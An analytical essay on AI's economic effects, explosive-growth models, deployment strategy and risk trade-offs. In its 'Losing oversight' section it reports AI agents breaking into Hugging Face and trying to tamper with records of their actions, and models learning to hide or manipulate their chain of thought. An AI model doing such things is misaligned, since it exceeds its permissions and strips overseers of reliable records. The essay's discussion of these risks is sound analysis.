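Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into products, getting people to use those products and reorganising firms around them. Faster AI research mainly speeds up invention. The later steps depend on how quickly people, organisations and laws adapt, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with adoption slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

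Electricity is the usual precedent. Power stations opened in American cities in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took about another twenty years to reach half. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The big gains came when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then rebuild the factory around the flow of work. In his 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones estimates that electricity and computers took 50 years to change the economy.

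American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and none of these inventions raised that rate for long. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about a journal article by Jones, a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth is still about 2 percent. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI could be the next of them. But every earlier invention left many tasks to people, so the record is a weaker guide to a technology that could do nearly all of those tasks.

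People who expect fast adoption point out that AI runs on computers and phones people already own. More than a billion people use it, and offices can start using it without constructing new buildings. AI can also do part of the installation work. Suppose the insurer's 18 months consist of three months connecting the system to its records, five rewriting and testing procedures, six waiting for the regulator and four retraining staff. If AI cuts the first two stages from eight months to one, the reorganisation takes 11 months, more than half of it spent waiting for the regulator. A new insurer could avoid most of the reorganisation by designing its procedures around AI from the start, but it would still need a licence, capital and customers.

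A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected have not appeared in practice. This is a fair description of how many people have tried AI, but a less accurate one of how much their employers have gained.

### What firms report

In the largest survey of employers, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The survey, *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, covered the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It questioned nearly 6,000 executives, according to People Matters, a trade publication.

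More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what a person achieved in those hours, total output would rise by less than 4 percent, and few firms could distinguish a change that small from everything else that affects their results. The executives' use may not match that of their programmers or call-centre staff, though.

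The survey is also getting old. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* dates the responses to between November 2025 and January 2026, before companies could buy Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6. For most of the three years the survey looked back on, only much weaker models were available. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Their employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' productivity forecast comes to less than half a percentage point a year, which would be noticeable next to 2 percent growth but far from transformative.

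A newer, smaller survey reached similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, March 2026) found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment, although larger companies expected cuts and smaller ones modest gains. The May version describes adoption among the 734 executives surveyed as widespread but shallow, with most firms buying subscriptions and little else. Measured productivity had improved less than the executives thought, probably because the gains had not yet increased revenue.

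Earlier waves of technology led firms to invest heavily in equipment, but so far AI has not. This fits the argument that AI can spread quickly because its users need no new machinery. It also fits the electricity story, since a firm that buys subscriptions and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the belts. We can't tell from the surveys which comparison is better, because both predict small effects at this stage.

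### The last tenth of a job

Amdahl's law applies to ordinary jobs as well as to research projects, so even a firm that reorganises completely may gain less than you would expect from its AI's abilities. Suppose a claims handler spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week reading files, checking policies and writing letters, and the other four visiting damaged homes. If AI reduces the 36 hours to zero and she spends the whole week on visits, she can settle ten times as many claims. Further improvements in the AI's reading or writing can't raise that figure.

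The same arithmetic makes the last tasks the most valuable to automate. Automating half the job doubles what one handler can do, automating 90 percent raises it tenfold, and automating 99 percent raises it a hundredfold. Economic gains could therefore be modest for years while AI systems learned most of each job, then very large when they learned the rest.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for gains to arrive unevenly. It models production as a series of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. If AI can do every step of processing a claim except the third, a person has to take over for that step and then hand the file back. Once AI can do the third step too, that saves the time the person spent on it and removes both handovers.

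But the tenfold gain assumes that the insurer has ten times as many claims to settle, and better AI would not create more claims. Instead, the insurer would employ fewer handlers. National output would rise only as the handlers who lost their jobs found useful work elsewhere, and builders would still have to repair the homes.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole American economy. Jones also developed the 1995 equation used to estimate the returns to AI research. He and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links".

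In their model, σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, which makes every task essential. Suppose machines could do some group of tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and that those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy today. Total output would then be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, accounts for about a third of the economy. Unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by about 19 percent (1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19). The gain would be 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and output would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

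The 19 percent figure assumes that the displaced office workers and their equipment stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, output from that work would rise by half. Total output would be 1.5 × 1.19, or nearly 1.8 times its original level. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so 19 percent is closer to the immediate effect, and the increase of nearly 80 percent is closer to what could follow years later.

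To measure how fast automation proceeds, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity, because that growth came mostly from moving more tasks to fast-improving machines.

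Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT "heroic", and the 3.6-point gap depends heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

In two simulations of the future, automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research makes more automation possible. One continues the historical pattern of American business, while in the other every kind of machine improves as fast as computers have.

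| | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person in 2040 | 3 percent above its old trend | 2.4 times its old trend |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13 percent above its old trend | Infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |
| Yearly growth in 2040 | A little over 2 percent | Almost 10 percent |

These figures come from the March 2026 version. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated gains in the historical case of 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, and people still quote those numbers. Jones's slides for a May talk show 4 and 15 percent, apparently for the same years, and raise growth in the computer case to 13 percent by 2040. These revisions are much smaller than the gap between the two columns, which depends on whether AI makes all machines improve much faster than they used to.

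The simulation starts in 2020 with economic growth already at 4.2 percent, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030. The real economy did not grow that fast in the early 2020s, so the simulation's dates are better read as years after some later starting point.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide between the two groups largely to their views of weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) illustrates the optimists' argument. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people seem likely to do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to make AI more productive than people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires. Human labour would then stop being the weak link, and growth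 would reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

This objection keeps the model but changes the date when machines take over physical work. The model's original date is the weakest part of the argument because it extends AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests to robots. Jones points out that more than twenty years have passed since self-driving cars succeeded in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, yet most cars still have drivers.

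### Research sectors that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much more dramatic result. It divides research into sectors such as AI software, computer chips and the rest of technology, where progress in one sector helps research in the others. For example, better software helps design better chips, and better chips can run more AIs doing research.

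The sectors can sustain each other's growth even if each would slow down alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips leads to a further improvement of 0.6 percent in the same sector and 0.5 percent in the other. These invented figures already allow for ideas getting harder to find. Software's gains would shrink if it improved alone, from 1 percent to 0.6 and then 0.36. But if both sectors start with a gain of 1 percent, each gains 1.1 percent in the next round (0.6 from its own progress and 0.5 from the other's), then 1.21 percent, and so on.

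Davidson and colleagues combine this technological loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research and chips. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues restate this condition as a requirement that each dollar spent on running AI models eventually bring in more than a dollar of output.

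They calculate how much automation explosive growth requires using only labour's share of income, the returns to research in each sector and the share of tasks that AI does. In their benchmark calibration, growth becomes explosive when AI does just 13 percent of tasks, spread equally across all sectors. At 8 percent, the steady growth rate doubles. The first few percentage points of automation therefore raise growth much less than the last few before the 13 percent threshold.

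Growth also depends on which tasks AI takes over. The difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in chip research than elsewhere, so automating a task there contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In another simulation, which is close to the research-first order, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

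In the equations, even explosive growth can be hard to notice for a long time. Jones and Tonetti give a simplified version in which a number Φ (phi) measures the strength of the feedback, and growth explodes if Φ exceeds 1. If growth starts at a rate *g*, the rate after *t* years is:

g ÷ (1 − (Φ − 1) × g × t)

Suppose growth starts at 2 percent. If Φ is 1.1, growth reaches only 2.2 percent after 50 years, although it eventually goes to infinity. If Φ is 2, growth reaches 4 percent after 25 years and 20 percent after 45, then goes to infinity within another five. In the first decade of this second case, growth rises from 2 to 2.5 percent, which is within the normal variation from one decade to the next.

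### Where the two models disagree

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Making up for a scarce task with more of another | Hard (σ = 0.3) | Much easier (σ = 1) |
| Share of tasks automated | Rises over time at a pace based on history | Set in advance for each sector |
| Research | One pool of ideas for the whole economy | Separate sectors that help one another |
| Fastest result | Infinite income shortly before 2060 | Infinite output within six years |

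The difference in σ accounts for much of the gap. Suppose AI does tasks that make up 10 percent of the economy, and nothing else changes. At σ = 1, every doubling of AI labour raises output by about 7 percent, without limit, so ten doublings double the economy. At σ = 0.3, even an infinite amount of AI labour raises output by less than 5 percent in total, because the price of AI work falls so fast as it becomes plentiful that its share of the economy shrinks, and further doublings add little to output.

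The history of computers supports Jones and Tonetti on this point. Computing became vastly cheaper and spread into almost every kind of work, but slides from Jones's talk show that information technology has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent of American output since 1985. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen a lot as its uses multiplied.

Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important and that their 13 percent threshold leaves them out, but they reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. The two sides therefore disagree less than you would expect from their headline figures, and mainly about how fast machines will take over tasks from people.

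In Jones and Tonetti's historical case, the share of tasks that people do initially shrinks by about 1.7 percent a year, and at that rate it would halve in about 41 years. In the computer case, it shrinks by 4 percent a year and would halve in 17 years. If AI systems halved it in five years, the decline would be much faster than any in their data. Nothing rules this out, but the surveys of firms show no sign that it has begun.

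Neither model settles what would follow a research phase inside an AI company. Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate AI sector that could grow faster than the rest of the economy, so it can't represent such a phase. The model by Davidson and colleagues can, but its six-year result leaves out the bottlenecks that the company's customers would face. They describe their findings as a statement about what is possible. One of the four, Anton Korinek, did this work at the University of Virginia and has since joined Anthropic's research institute.

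### From output to chips

The economic loop depends on people turning extra output into more AI. Suppose $1 billion worth of chips adds $1.5 billion to output over the chips' lifetime. If firms and investors put half of that into new chips, the next round is $750 million and the loop fades. If they put in 80 percent, the next round is $1.2 billion and the loop grows. A high return on AI is therefore not enough if most of the gain goes into wages, taxes and dividends that people spend on other things.

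Investors have so far put in money well ahead of the returns. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Five more years at that pace would multiply the stock by about 380.

The electricity supply makes this pace hard to sustain. Even if the energy needed for each calculation fell by 30 percent a year, AI would need about 2.3 times as much electricity each year as the year before. If AI uses 0.5 percent of the world's electricity today, it would need about a third of the present supply after five years. Under present rules, power companies can't build gas turbines, solar farms and transmission lines nearly that fast, so either the doublings would have to slow down or chip efficiency would have to improve much faster.

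Chips have a similar limit. Manufacturers can increase the supply of AI chips quickly at first by switching production lines from phone and computer chips. Once AI chips take up most of the advanced factories' output, further growth depends on new factories, which take years to build and equip. AI could speed up the design of these factories, but concrete would still need time to set, and the specialised machines inside have long supply chains.

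Neighbours can also stop a data centre that has both chips and power. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and the use of water and land. A company can often build elsewhere, so opposition is more likely to delay its expansion by months than to end it, but that delay matters if a competitor's data centre is already running.

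All these obstacles affect the spread of AI through the economy more than they affect research inside one company. An AI company can improve its software on the chips it already has, but serving every office in the country requires many more chips.

### Factories and robots

A larger expansion could follow if AI learned to direct physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI systems tell human workers what to do, perhaps through a phone or a headset, so that an untrained person can assemble a machine or repair a pump. Davidson and Hadshar argue this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. At first, the whole system can copy itself about once a year. In the last and most speculative stage, microscopic machines copy themselves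 in days or weeks.

Economists agree that automation would speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly accelerate growth even without automated research. Today, a second factory adds less than the first if there aren't enough workers to run both. Full automation would remove that limit because the machines would run themselves.

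How much growth would rise depends on how much people reinvest and how productive the machines are. If machines do everything, the economy's growth rate is roughly:

share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − depreciation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people invest 20 percent of output, each dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent, which is no faster than their economy grows with human workers. If people invested half of output, growth would be 15 percent. Even at that rate of investment, the economy would double every year only if each dollar of capital yielded about $2.10 a year, more than five times as much as today. That is more plausible than it sounds, because much of today's capital consists of houses and roads, and a robot factory could run day and night.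 But self-copying machines would still have to be very cheap or very productive to expand as fast as Davidson and Hadshar suggest.

Growth would keep accelerating only if research kept improving the machines; otherwise it would settle at a high but constant rate. An AI company that had already automated its research would have a head start on those improvements, though robots would still need testing in real factories. Bayesian Investor, who expects capable robots around 2030, thinks energy would then become one of the main limits on growth.

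### A sudden release or a series of steps

Which systems Larch releases also affects how fast the economy changes. Suppose it builds systems in months 0, 12 and 24 that can do 50, 75 and 90 percent of the work in a typical office job. If it releases each one immediately and customers need a year to reorganise around it, output per worker can rise to 2, 4 and then 10 times its old level. If Larch instead keeps the first two for its own research and releases only the third, firms with no experience of AI might need two years to reorganise, or only six months if the system can do most of the reorganising itself.

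| Month | Three releases | One release, unprepared firms | One release, AI does most of the reorganising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 times the old output per worker | No change | No change |
| 24 | 4 times | No change | No change |
| 30 | 4 times | No change | 10 times |
| 36 | 10 times | No change | 10 times |
| 48 | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

A sudden release can therefore bring the full gain either earlier or later than a series of steps. Either way, the change is sharper, because firms go straight from the old level to ten times that level. A series of steps also has a drawback that isn't in the table. A firm that expects a better system next year may put off reorganising around this year's, and one that goes ahead may have to reorganise again.

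A single large release would also run into the chip shortage immediately. When a company releases its systems in steps, each release brings in revenue and leads to orders for the chips and power stations that the next will need. After a long research phase, the world would have only the chips ordered for weaker AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run 2 million to 200 million automated researchers, compared with more than 160 million workers in the United States alone. At the low end of that range, most firms would have to wait for capacity, and the system would go first to those that could pay the most.

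AI's harms could spread faster than its benefits. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use a newly released system to break into a payment network while an insurer was still rewriting its procedures to use that system.

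## Is a fast or a gradual spread better?

How fast AI capabilities grow and how soon companies release each new system are separate choices. A company can slow its research and still sell every model on the day it is ready, or it can speed up its research and keep the results to itself. Someone who wants to "slow AI down" may mean either choice or both, which gives four combinations:

| Growth | Release | Main attraction | Main danger |
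|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Early and wide | People learn from each system before a much stronger one exists | Anyone can misuse each system |
| Gradual | Late or restricted | Both safety researchers and defenders get time | Benefits come late and reach few people |
| Fast | Early and wide | Benefits arrive soonest | Institutions can't keep up |
| Fast | Late or restricted | Developers can check or use strong systems before others get them | A few organisations gain a huge lead |

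OpenAI has long said that it favours gradual growth with early release. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, would be better than a sudden one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours fast growth followed by a short delay before full deployment. People who want coordinated pauses usually want slower growth, and often tighter limits on release as well. Few people argue for fast growth with immediate release of everything, but competition pushes companies towards it.

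Companies also switch between combinations. In August 2026 Anthropic was heavily using Model 2, which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models that it did not intend to release. That same month OpenAI slowed both growth and release by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run and delaying its Astra model while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

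### Learning from weaker systems

OpenAI releases its systems step by step, a policy it calls "iterative deployment". According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company expects a series of increasingly useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only rehearse for the leap, so they had to treat existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. This is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced.

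A gradual spread also lets customers learn from weaker AI systems before they rely on stronger ones. An insurer that catches an AI system inventing policy clauses in letters has a good reason to add checks before it lets a stronger system pay claims. If the insurer's first AI system can already run the whole department, the insurer may discover the problem only after paying thousands of false claims.

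Ord lists several dangers of faster growth. Larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from harm done by AI of intermediate power. They would also widen the gap between the leading company and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. And faster growth would probably speed up the creation of risks more than it would speed up the things that reduce them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding.

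These dangers come mainly from how fast capabilities grow. Fast growth brings large jumps even when a company releases every model immediately, so iterative deployment works as OpenAI intends only if growth is gradual. Altman partly accepts this, writing that society needs time to adapt to each level of capability. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

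Learning from weaker systems also helps only if the lessons still apply to stronger ones. OpenAI warns that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. It presents this as support for iterative deployment, but the failures appeared during limited internal use. The case supports gradually exposing a model to real work, which a company can do without releasing it to the public.

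### Does early release feed the race?

Sales pay for chips, and a successful release attracts investors and spurs competitors. Releasing AI systems early can therefore speed up the growth in capabilities that society is trying to adapt to.

It can also put pressure on safeguards. Anthropic was trying to relax some of the protections on its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained about frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This doesn't necessarily make the models more dangerous, since blocking harmless requests protects nobody. But a company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to side with customers in doubtful cases.

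A company that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example from the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

However, companies that withheld their models would still compete to build the best internal system, and investors might fund them in the hope of later sales. A company that slowed capability growth on its own would face a similar problem. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors continued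 "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Anthropic now wants the world to have the option of a pause that several well-resourced companies in several countries would join under the same conditions. It expects it would slow down or stop if others near the frontier verifiably did so. It argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. OpenAI slowed down on its own in August, but only in part of its research.

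### The cost of delay

Chan and colleagues point out that faster AI progress could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. For someone with a fatal illness, a one-year delay may determine whether they live long enough to be cured.

The harm from a delay in AI progress depends on when it happens. If AI systems able to design good medicines arrive six months late, the medicines may arrive six months late too. But once AI can design medicines quickly, clinical trials limit how soon patients get them, so a delay to further AI progress harms patients less.

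Bostrom makes a detailed case for speed in a 2026 paper that considers only the interests of people already alive. Nearly all of them will die within a century without enormous medical advances, which superintelligence might bring. Suppose the average person has 40 years left and would live another 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Someone who cared only about expected years of life should accept up to a 97 percent risk of immediate death (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). Accepting a high risk of catastrophe is still often the best choice in Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for safety progress and discount distant years.

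But even if a risk is worth accepting, it may be better to take it later. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75 percent of the world's population. If waiting a year would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more of the people now alive than would die during that year. How long to wait therefore depends mostly on how quickly safety improves.

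Bostrom often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he reasons that safety researchers would probably learn fastest just after they had a real AGI to study, so a pause of weeks or months then would be more useful than the same pause earlier. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The plan also requires a company to pause when its lead is most valuable.

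Critics object to the way he adds up lives. At the break-even point, the simple calculation treats a 97 percent risk to everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97 percent of people to give the rest 1,400 years each. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was posted to the online forum LessWrong, a commenter compared it to a planner scheduling risky surgery without asking the patient. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

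Delay has risks of its own. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives people more time to make AI safe but leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that a safe superintelligence might remove. Delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is the larger danger and to increase it if the other dangers are larger.

### When threats spread by themselves

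Chan and colleagues worry that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, especially where AI speeds up threats more than protection against them. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would then spread on its own, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time.

Suppose cases in an outbreak double every five days, and a vaccine takes 30 days to design and another 70 to make and deliver. Even if AI cuts the design time to zero, cases will still double 14 times in the remaining 70 days, growing from 100 to about 1.6 million before the first doses arrive.

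One reply is differential technology development, which *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes as steering innovation so that defences advance faster than the means of attack. Altman calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen, which people can prepare before they know what the next one will be. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI also supports a California bill that would make companies selling synthetic genes, or the machines that make them, follow federal screening standards. These measures need factories, stockpiles and laws, so they work best if dangerous biological capabilities grow slowly or reach the public late.

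History gives some reason for optimism. *The offense-defense balance rarely changes*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. But sequencing only lets people read genomes, and building a virus takes much more than that. One commenter replied that a single large enough shift in favor of attackers would be fatal, however stable the balance had been before.

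### Giving defenders a head start

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work at the speed of software. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that growing investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simple example shows why. A program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one, and defenders fix every flaw they find.

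| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attackers find |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 50 percent | 25 |
| 90 percent | 9 |
| 99 percent | 1 |

If better AI raises the share of flaws that attackers and defenders each find from 10 to 50 percent, the program becomes less safe, but if it raises both shares to 99 percent, the program becomes much safer. Restricted release can help defenders avoid the dangerous middle range. If defenders reach 90 percent while attackers are still at 10, only one flaw is left for the attackers.

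This is the reasoning behind what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls the "defender's window". In *The Defender's Window*, he explains that earlier in 2026 OpenAI began releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. Anthropic did much the same with Project Glasswing. But the window is short. Brockman estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind frontier models at hacking. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has similar capabilities or will have them in just under a year.

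Defenders also have to repair what they find. If both sides find 90 percent of the flaws but defenders fix only half of theirs, attackers can use about 50 of every 100 flaws instead of 9. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in Project Glasswing's first weeks, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

Many organisations are slow to install security fixes even when they are available. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Organisations with weak security have often avoided attack because skilled attackers are scarce and prefer richer targets. AI could make it worthwhile to attack almost anyone. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest more in security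 only after they suffer serious damage.

A restricted release mostly helps large organisations with good security teams. A small clinic outside the trusted group would have to wait for a general release to get the kind of help Brockman got from OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. When he asked it to check his personal website, it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. A short restricted period followed by wide release therefore seems better than either immediate release or indefinite secrecy, at least for hacking abilities.

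OpenAI also mentions the possibility of releasing technologies an AI system develops without releasing the system itself. A company could distribute security fixes or a new vaccine this way, and few people would be able to misuse the model. The company would then decide which problems its AI worked on.

### Losing oversight

As AI systems take over research, people get fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could then "poison" the development of its successors. The records of what AI systems did might also be unreliable. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

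OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It avoids training directly on this text so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the method is becoming less dependable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more reasoning without writing it out.

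AI could also speed up safety research. Pachocki says progress in alignment has usually been closely tied to general AI progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only with models that reason in writing. A company that stopped all work on capabilities might therefore lose some safety research too.

But safety may not keep pace with faster research. According to Pachocki, current methods improve abilities faster when those abilities are easy to measure. An automated researcher can't easily check, for example, whether a model will stay honest when nobody is watching. He thinks companies should direct automated research towards safety and slow down when their confidence in safety falls behind. In his view, no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

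Holding back a release does little to reduce this danger, because the research goes on inside the company. A wide release could help outsiders find faults, but it would also put a flawed system in many more places. Slower capability growth deals with the problem more directly by giving people time to check each system before it builds the next.

### Checks on power

Courts, competitors and rival states can restrain a powerful organisation only while it can't vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre them. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would remove this restraint. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. A government that automated its main functions would also need fewer people to cooperate in order to seize more power.

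The usual reply is that capabilities spread. Altman wants to put AI in as many hands as possible so that a few companies do not control superintelligence. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. At the present pace, that limits the leaders' advantage, but if progress sped up, four months would be a much larger lead in capabilities.

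Even when customers can use the same model as the company that built it, the company has more power because it can run millions of copies and decide what customers may do with theirs. Pachocki warns that a few people with a large computer may soon be able to do work that once took thousands of experts. Wide release helps more when many organisations also have enough chips to use the model.

Measures against misuse can make concentration of power worse. Letting only the developer and its chosen partners use a system reduces access for criminals, but also for journalists, opposition parties and small states. Slowing growth has a similar problem if one government controls the process. Chan and colleagues warn that the government could slow research at every company except its favourite. Shared rules and independent inspectors could reduce this danger, but would take time to set up.

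### Forecasts and values

The case for slowing growth depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve. If returns to research fall or researchers run short of chips for experiments, growth may stay gradual on its own, and a pause would delay benefits for little gain. If research speeds up tenfold, ordinary institutions would have little chance of adapting before the next system arrives. The case for restricting release depends on how soon others build something similar and how much defenders repair before then. Researchers can measure some of this, and better data could bring the two sides closer.

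Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect forecasts, because they come from different values. Suppose everyone agreed that waiting a year would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who cared only about people now alive would probably go ahead, because about 60 million of them would die during that year and the lower risk would save only about 8 million in expectation. Someone who also cared about all future generations would probably wait.

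People can also disagree about which danger is worse, even when they agree on how likely each one is. Early release gives more people the means to do harm, while restricted release gives a few people more power over everyone else. Someone who most fears an engineered pandemic will accept more secrecy than someone who most fears a dictatorship.

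## How could outsiders tell which path is under way?

Most of the evidence that would distinguish the research-first order from the economy-first order is inside AI companies. In month 10 of the research-first Larch story, Larch's algorithms are four times as efficient as they were in month 3, and model B is running the research. But customers still have the model they were using before month 0, so to outsiders Larch's progress seems to have stalled.

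### Why economic output is a late signal

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor guide, even though governments publish output figures every quarter and Christiano's forecast of a gradual change was about how quickly output would double. Kokotajlo was most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays, so either could come years before the other.

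Some of his scenarios resemble the research-first order. In one, rival superpowers hoard their technology, so most of the world's best AI research is never for sale and adds little to output. In another, which he calls a "sonic boom", research tools improve so quickly that developers build several better generations before the early ones raise growth. Cost could also separate the two events. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice.

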